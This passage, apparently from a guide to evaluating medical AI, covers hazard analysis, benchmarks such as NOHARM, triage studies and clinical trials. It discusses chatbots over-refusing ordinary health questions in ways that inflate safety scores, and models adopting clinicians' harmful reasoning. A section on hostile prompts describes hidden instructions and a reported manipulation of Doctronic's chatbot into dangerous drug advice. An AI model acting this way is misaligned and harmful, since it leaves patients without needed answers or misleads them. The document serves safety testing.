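The limits can be criticized as arbitrary, and Bellibatlu and colleagues largely concede this, calling them starting values that users should recalibrate for each purpose. In their example with simulated patients, the software failed the first test with a limit of 5% and passed with a limit of 7.5%. A third test seems badly designed for some products. It moves the cut-off between 10% and 90% risk and fails the software if more than 10% of patients change category. If the normal cut-off is 50% and a fifth of patients truly have a 30% risk,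 a perfectly calibrated score would fail.

An arbitrary limit is still useful if the evaluator sets it before the test, but a better one would reflect the consequences of each kind of error. On the London images, NEC's software detected roughly 120 more cases needing referral than EyeArt did, but sent about 50,000 more visits to human graders, or around 400 for each extra case. A programme with plenty of graders might accept the extra work, but in one with a long backlog it might delay treatment for patients whose disease both systems had detected.

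## Testing for harm before patients are exposed

Sensitivity gives every missed case the same weight, whether the patient was mildly ill or about to die. To test for harm, evaluators start with the injuries a product could cause and work back to the failures that would lead to them.

### Hazard analysis

The risk-management standard ISO 14971 gives makers a procedure for this. The maker:

1. states the product's intended use and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it;
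2. lists what could go wrong;
3. traces each failure through the events that would lead to an injury;
4. rates the injury's severity and probability;
5. reduces any risk it considers unacceptable, preferably by changing the design rather than adding a warning, and checks that the change works.

The standard lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable. Following it also doesn't ensure that the maker thinks of every possible failure, so an independent evaluator should write its own list of possible failures before reading the maker's.

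Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has felt sick and tired since the morning and that her jaw aches. She is having a heart attack, but the chatbot suggests indigestion, so she stays at home and part of her heart muscle dies. The severity of this harm is obvious, but estimating its probability takes several steps. Say 100,000 people a year describe symptoms like hers, and 2,000 of them are having a heart attack. The chatbot falsely reassures 5% of the 2,000, which is 100 people. Half of those 100 stay at home when they would otherwise have sought help, and one in ten of those 50 dies or suffers lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The result is five deaths or lasting injuries a year. Test cases can measure only the 5%, because the other figures depend on who uses the product and what they do with its advice.

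The analyst then writes a test for each way the chatbot could fail these patients:

| Failure | Possible injury | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures a patient with unusual symptoms | Death or heart damage | Heart attacks with and without chest pain, in everyday wording |
| Names the danger but omits the advice to call an ambulance | Death or heart damage | Check each reply for the action and how soon to take it |
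| Gives way when the patient says her husband thinks it is heartburn | Death or heart damage | The same case with and without the husband's remark |
| Asks question after question before reacting | Damage from lost time | Scripted conversations, counting the turns before it advises emergency care |
| Refuses to discuss chest pain | Delay, if the patient gives up | Count refusals that offer no safe next step |
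| Sends a patient with a strained muscle to hospital | Needless tests, and delay for sicker patients | Harmless cases, counting the emergency referrals |

Needless referrals can do a lot of harm because so many more people are well than ill. If the chatbot sends 30% of the 98,000 people without a heart attack to an emergency department, it causes 29,400 visits. The maker could adjust it to miss half as many heart attacks but refer another 10% of the people who aren't having one. That would prevent two or three serious injuries a year and add 9,800 visits, or nearly 4,000 for each injury prevented. A city with crowded emergency departments might reasonably decide against this change.

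Utah has published something close to a hazard analysis of a working product, the Doctronic service that renews prescriptions in a state pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) starts from what the service may not know. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not that her kidneys have begun to fail or that a hospital doctor told her to stop taking one of them. The pilot's main protection is its list of about 190 permitted drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards still had concerns about several drugs on the list, and in May 2026 the office proposed further controls:

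| Drug | Injury feared | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Dangerous heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding, including in the brain | Ask about warning signs, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor; require current laboratory results and regular doctor's visits |
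| Prednisone and similar steroids | High blood sugar, bone loss, suppressed adrenal glands | Never renew short courses automatically; require a doctor's visit at day 60 of long-term prednisone use, then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed blood salts or blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Several of these controls depend on laboratory results, so the original exclusion had been less effective than it sounded. The office asks Doctronic to document the safeguards. A tester would also want to check whether they work, for instance by having simulated patients on a blood thinner mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, in their own words and counting how often the service sends them to a doctor.

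The memorandum also considers patients who run out of medicine, and cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking medicines as prescribed. People stop taking medicines for many reasons, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. But a safety analysis that ignored the deaths would favour doing nothing.

### The FDA's ten benchmarking elements

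A hazard analysis covers one product. For generative devices in general, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes ten elements of what it calls benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing without patients. Which of them apply to a device would depend on its intended use and its place on the FDA's risk grid. Innolitics lists the elements and what each would probe:

| Group | Element | What testers would probe |
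|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates as a case gets worse; false reassurance; too little and too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, hidden instructions, emotional manipulation, gradual drift off the task, and over-refusal |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
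| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons not to give a treatment, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, completeness of the possible diagnoses, settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
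| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients can understand the output, empathy, coercive language, encouragement of automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of information, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing when a software tool has failed, stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

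Agentic systems produce text and also carry out tasks, such as ordering a test or sending a prescription. An agentic system may send a wrong prescription straight to a pharmacy, whereas a chatbot's mistake can cause harm only if someone believes it.

Over-refusal appears in the list because a device that refused every question would get a perfect score on any test that counted only harmful replies. A developer could also improve a mediocre score by making the product refuse more often. But a patient who asks whether two of her medicines are safe together needs an answer, and may guess if she doesn't get one. Testers can detect over-refusal by pairing each request that the device should refuse with a similar one that it should answer, and reporting the error rate for each kind.

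The ten elements don't set passing scores. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". That works for common tasks, but for rare and dangerous errors, testers would first have to measure how often a median clinician makes them, which could require a test as large as the one for the device.

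### NOHARM and errors of omission

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that scores treatment plans on both what they recommend and what they leave out. They based the cases on real written consultations at Stanford, in which primary-care doctors asked specialists for advice about patients. They changed details to protect the patients' identities, and specialists approved 100 cases across ten specialties.

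For these cases, Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, while a 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 counted as uncertain and carried no harm rating. In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the next infusion with precautions, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer.

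In 2026, researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. If a doctor had followed each system's plans exactly, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases would have carried potential for severe harm, depending on the system. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that looked only for dangerous statements would have missed most of them, and a doctor might also miss them when everything the plan does say is correct. But the scoring probably exaggerates the problem, because it often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it. Many of the missing items were also counselling or follow-up, which a competent doctor might arrange without prompting. Wu and colleagues say their figures describe this set of cases and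 are not rates of harm to real patients.

Specialists also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model scored worse on the altered cases. A product tested on one tidy version of each case may therefore do worse when doctors describe the same problem in their own way.

Doctors did not reliably make up for the systems' errors or make full use of their good advice. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist doctors wrote better plans with help from GPT-5.4 than without AI, but often left out appropriate actions the model had suggested.

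### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message contained a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Testing 16 variants of each of the resulting 60 vignettes produced 960 replies.

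Three physicians set the right level of care, using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had one right answer:

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
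| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it never sent them to an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 replies to the emergency vignettes (52%), it wrongly told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One reply described a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but still didn't send the patient to hospital.

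The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 replies. Including those replies would lower the failure rate for emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192) without making ChatGPT Health any safer. Hand-picked hard cases are good for finding faults, and this test found a serious one, but they can't show how often patients will encounter it, because the testers decide how many hard cases to include. To estimate that, an evaluator needs a random sample of real conversations, or at least the share of real conversations that resemble each test case. If one conversation in 1,000 involved an emergency of the kind ChatGPT Health handled badly, and it got half of those wrong, the fault would affect one conversation in 2,000.

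The form of the question also affects the measured under-triage rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic version of each vignette through six newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the rewritten messages but made the models choose a letter.

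Most of that variation arose when graders converted free-text answers to levels on a scale. Many of these answers advised same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high or breathing got worse. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders recorded "within 24 to 48 hours". A real patient could have taken the reading and replied with the result, but neither test allowed this.

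Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case against treating 52% as the rate at which AI misses emergencies, but they don't show that the asthma result was an artefact. Even with the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department for that patient in only 4 of 12 runs when given symptoms alone. Fraile Navarro's clinician reviewer doubted that the patient needed to go at once, while Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay. A vignette is a poor basis for a pass mark if specialists can't agree on the right answer.

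Testers could detect another failure without grading, by checking whether a crisis helpline banner appeared. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could not have found this failure by measuring average accuracy.

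ChatGPT Health ran on a version of gpt-5-mini when the team tested it from 9 to 11 January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the researchers plan to test later versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models but not ChatGPT Health itself.

Models from mid-2026 still made dangerous errors on hard cases. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three public chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung disease (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A third of the questions described emergencies. Two lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

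| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is four of 50 emergencies. Xiao and colleagues describe their question set as a stress test that does not reflect what patients usually ask. Companies have released newer models since July.

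Dedicated symptom checkers have made similar mistakes. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study, compared advice from two checkers already in public use with physicians' judgements for 37 emergency-department patients. Ada's advice was unsafe for five patients (14%) and WebMD's for seven (19%). With so few patients, Ada's true rate could be from about 6% to 28%, so the study doesn't show which was safer.

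### Misleading and hostile prompts

Adverse safety testing means searching, before release, for inputs and situations in which a system produces harmful output. AI developers usually call it red-teaming. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that they adapted it from security testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a system.

In medicine, a prompt can cause harm without hostile intent. When patients told ChatGPT Health that a friend or relative had played down their symptoms, or made a similarly misleading remark, its recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Just over half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, but nearly all recommendations made after such a remark stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

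Doctors can mislead a model too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models by giving them a clinician's mistaken reasoning along with the case. The models' diagnoses became less accurate, and some models repeated the clinician's harmful next steps. This is a serious weakness in a tool used for second opinions, because doctors most need it to disagree when they are wrong.

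The researchers then ran each case several times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in most runs. This reduced the harmful repetition at every level of severity. In 10 of the 21 models, it eliminated repetition of recommendations that could cause death. The other 11 each repeated at least one such recommendation in most runs, so majority voting could not remove it.

An attacker can give the system false background information, hide instructions in a document it reads, or keep up pressure over a long conversation. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard reported manipulating Doctronic's public chatbot into giving false and dangerous drug information. Doctronic replied that the Utah pilot has separate checks on which drugs it can renew. To test the pilot fairly, testers would have to attack the service with those checks in place.

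A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is, because the attacker searched for an input that worked. The hazard analysis has to estimate how many people would try the same thing and who would be harmed. Someone who tricks a chatbot in their own session mostly endangers themselves, but instructions hidden in a referral letter could harm a patient who doesn't know about them.

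### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

Suppose a test produces no harmful replies at all. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If harm occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p. So with 95% confidence, the rate of harm is no higher than about 3/n. If the test finds one harmful reply, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

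| Rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is harmful | Cases needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how many people use the product. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. If each asked one question and one reply in 10,000 was harmful, 4,000 people a day would receive a harmful reply.

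The 3/n rule requires independent cases. Variants of one case are not independent, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on others. NOHARM has 100 cases in 11 versions each, or 1,100 items, and Wu and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85 among results from the same case. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (11 − 1) × the correlation, which leaves the equivalent of about 120 to 180 independent cases. If a system got through all 1,100 items without a harmful reply, the uncorrected rule would put the upper limit on its rate of harm at 0.3%, but the corrected limit would be between about 1.6% and 2.6%.

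Testers also have to repeat cases, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.98ⁿ, so testers need at least 149 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Asking twice, as Xiao and colleagues did, would reveal the fault only 4% of the time, and asking ten times would reveal it 18% of the time.

A model's answer can change when the prompt is reworded, as well as between runs of the same prompt. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024) measured the two effects separately. Researchers combined nine prompts with 391 simulated disaster victims and ran each combination ten times on GPT-4, for 35,190 triage decisions. They called consistency under the same prompt repeatability and consistency between prompts reproducibility. A developer can often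 improve repeatability by changing the model's settings, but answers may still vary when patients describe the same symptoms in different words.

An evaluator who can afford 30,000 replies could test 30,000 different cases once each or about 200 cases 149 times each. Testing many different cases gives a better estimate of how often harm occurs across a population, but repeats are better for the few situations in which even an occasional failure could kill someone, such as the heart attack with no chest pain.

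### Who decides what counts as harm

A clinician who spent two minutes on each of 30,000 replies would need 1,000 hours, and a panel of three would need 3,000 in total. Panels are worth the extra time because clinicians disagree. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* attributes inconsistent ratings to changing medical evidence and a lack of clinical consensus, which better instructions to the graders can't fully resolve.

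An evaluator therefore needs a rule for handling disagreement, and the rule affects the result. NOHARM counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise placed it in a lower category. This protects a developer from one unusually strict physician, but lets one lenient physician overrule two colleagues. For 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all ratings fell within three neighbouring points on the nine-point scale. That figure excludes the uncertain actions, on which clinicians would probably disagree most.

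Language models can do some of the grading. Wu and colleagues had models identify which of the listed actions each plan contained. On a sample of 1,410 labels, the models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the models only had to match text to a list, because the physicians had already decided how harmful each action or omission would be.

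Models asked to judge quality or harm for themselves do much worse. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research by Nasser that found agreement of about 0.04 between models giving absolute scores, which is hardly better than chance, although each model was consistent with itself. A single model can therefore look reliable even when a different one would have given quite different scores. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of models instead, which produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 medical answers, or 35 per answer. A panel reduces the influence of any one model's errors, but the models can all miss the same problem, so the evaluator still has to compare their scores with clinicians'.

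Clinicians who check a model's grading may find that the problem is in the answer key. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to convert free-text answers into triage levels. A clinician reviewed 15 difficult cases and in each one agreed with at least one of the models about which level the answer had recommended. But the clinician's own view of the right level of care matched the answer key in only six cases.

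*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* suggests a practical compromise in which models clear the replies that look safe and clinicians read the rest. If three of 30,000 replies were harmful, and the judging model caught 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, clinicians would read only about 300 replies but have about a 50% chance of seeing all three harmful ones. With the same model, a test in which clinicians found no harm could rule out only harm rates above 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they had read every reply.

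To measure the 80% figure, the evaluator can mix in replies that clinicians already know to be harmful and count how many the judge catches. Rechecking a few hundred cleared replies wouldn't work, because harmful ones are so rare that the sample would probably contain none. The known harmful replies should include plans that leave out something important, since omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The developer should not have used the same judge to improve the product, because the product may then get better ratings from that judge without being safer.

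## Silent trials, simulated patients and clinical trials

In a benchmark, nobody is ill and nobody acts on the answer. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices therefore adds a second stage of testing, which the agency calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. Retrospective evaluation: testers run the device on inputs from real patients whose care is over.
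2. A silent trial, or "shadow deployment": the device runs on live patients' data, but the people giving care cannot see its output.
3. Simulated patients: trained actors talk to the device.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study: researchers enrol patients, let the device influence their care and follow them, sometimes with a randomised comparison group.

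Companies would not have to use all five. The FDA says some products may not need a prospective study, and Arnold & Porter notes that the agency has asked how companies should choose an approach and justify the choice. The order is also only approximate, since an actor playing a patient is in no danger, while a silent trial runs alongside the care of real patients who may be in danger.

### Past records and silent trials

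A company testing a triage assistant for an emergency department can run it on last year's nurses' notes and compare the urgency it proposes with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. This can reveal failures that a benchmark missed, because real notes contain abbreviations, misspellings and contradictions that people rarely write into test cases. The main expense is clinicians' time spent deciding the right answers, and the only risk to patients is to their privacy. The FDA would let companies add artificial cases where real ones are scarce, which helps with rare emergencies, but these cases are likely to be as tidy as benchmark questions.

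Old records can give the software information that it would not have had at the time. A nurse may have corrected a note an hour later, or the record may list a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. In a silent trial, the software has only the record as it stands at that minute. Testers also learn from the trial how many alerts staff would get per shift.

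A model's performance can drop sharply in a silent trial. Kwong and colleagues (2022) described a silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds. The model's AUROC fell from about 0.9 in development to about 0.5, no better than chance, partly because the new patients and images differed from those used to build it. The hospital could correct the problem before any doctor had relied on the model.

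Hiding the output also gives cleaner measurements, because alerts that staff cannot see do not change who develops sepsis.

The hospital has to connect the system to its records, which takes much of the same work as real use would, and then wait for enough cases. If the department sees 200 people a day and 5% need a doctor at once, it takes 39 days to collect the 385 emergencies needed to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points. Collecting that many cases of a condition that affects one arrival in 1,000 would take more than five years.

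A silent trial does not change anyone's care, even if the software detects a danger that the staff have missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI assistant was running silently for a comparison group of clinicians when a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them, and the patient died. Reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

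In a silent trial, evaluators have to decide beforehand whether anyone will watch the AI's hidden output and when that person should warn staff. If they pass on every alert, the trial is no longer silent. A rule covering only immediate threats to life would keep most cases silent, but staff would still receive some warnings from software whose reliability nobody has yet established.

### Simulated patients and the Oxford experiment

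Testers can use simulated patients, played by actors, to check whether a conversational system asks the question that would reveal a danger to the patient. Actors can present the same heart attack fifty times without endangering anyone. At 15 minutes each, 300 conversations take 75 hours of acting, plus the time clinicians spend grading them. But actors have learned which facts matter, which real patients often don't know.

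In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

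Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task.

The transcripts help to explain the fall from 95% to under 35%. Many participants left out important details, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, so much of the drop came after that. They typically suggested two or more conditions, most of them wrong, and participants had no good way to choose among them.

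A model might fix both problems by asking better questions and ending with one clear instruction, but more medical knowledge would not fix either. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may already do this better. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less clearly if frightened.

The Oxford researchers also had language models play the participants, which would be far cheaper than recruiting people. These simulated users got better results than the human ones, and their scores poorly predicted how people would do. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the most important failures, those that occur when real people use it.

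### Clinicians as judges of real cases

Clinician adjudication uses real patients' cases, which are messier than those scripted for actors, and it can assess outputs that have no single right answer. Patients face no extra medical risk if the reviewers work on finished cases. The method takes a lot of physicians' time. To evaluate Penda's assistant, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the software.

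Despite training and worked examples, pairs of these physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement). Individual misjudgements partly cancel out over thousands of visits, but they could easily change the result of a test of 100 cases. Innolitics reports that the FDA has asked how to set sample sizes for such studies and has acknowledged that they may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness.

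Using a language model instead of the physicians to rate visits would make larger samples affordable, but it could also inflate the result. The physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used the assistant, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same form showed 21.5% fewer. The assistant also ran on an OpenAI model, and Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates favorably.

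Human reviewers may have a milder form of the same problem because they see the note but not the patient. By the end of the study, clinicians with the assistant wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A reviewer may find fewer faults in a fuller note even if the patient received the same care, so researchers have to follow patients to learn whether they do better.

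### Mammograms in the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to the usual two readers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the early results, radiologists using the software had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

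Finding more cancers does not necessarily help, because some would never have caused illness. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Good screening should leave few of them. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI arrangement would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than usual. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the result in January 2026:

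| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under the limit of 1.20, so the arrangement passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction in later breast cancer diagnoses.

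The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had about 11 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, at the next screening round, or never. This also makes the rise in sensitivity ambiguous, because a harmless cancer found at screening still counts as a success.

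MASAI gives good evidence that this software, used in this way, can save radiologists a lot of work without a large rise in missed cancers. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the trial, which was large enough to detect problems that a test on a few hundred stored mammograms would miss.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

At Penda Health's clinics, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. The company's assistant, AI Consult, advises the officer, who makes every decision. It sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points in the visit and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to read. Red means a serious problem, and the officer has to acknowledge the warning before continuing.

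Two evaluations took place in 2025, one after the other. Korom and colleagues studied the first rollout, in which Penda randomly gave the assistant to half the clinicians in each clinic. The second evaluation was a trial with patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). The University of Birmingham, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes this trial as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

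| | Rollout study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no significant difference |
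| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The rollout study's figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the assistant and 57% without it. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' reports can also mislead. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had not (12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied with getting a medicine.

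OpenAI took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes, so the study was not independent. The later trial was much closer to independent. Research assistants from outside Penda telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. None of them knew which clinicians had the assistant. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

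Treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the control group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences among clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures show a benefit or a harm.

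The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, so some control clinicians may have kept habits learned from the assistant.

Clinicians often ignored good advice in both evaluations. Early in the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. After Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, this fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the warnings. The later trial added no such incentives. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians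 had fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. Penda's coaching may have contributed as much to the rollout results as the software did.

Other trials have measured outcomes that are easier to change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who then read its summary. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after a chat and 4.41 minutes without one, and patients and doctors rated them better when the patient had used the chatbot. Shorter consultations could help a crowded hospital, but they are an improvement only if the specialist misses nothing. The trial's main measures were time and opinions, and the patients knew whether they had used the chatbot.

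Some harms also take longer than a two-week follow-up to appear. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the software was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Relying on the software may have weakened the doctors' own skills, although the study was observational and something else may have caused the drop. An ordinary trial would not detect this loss of skill, because it compares people who have the software with people who never had it.

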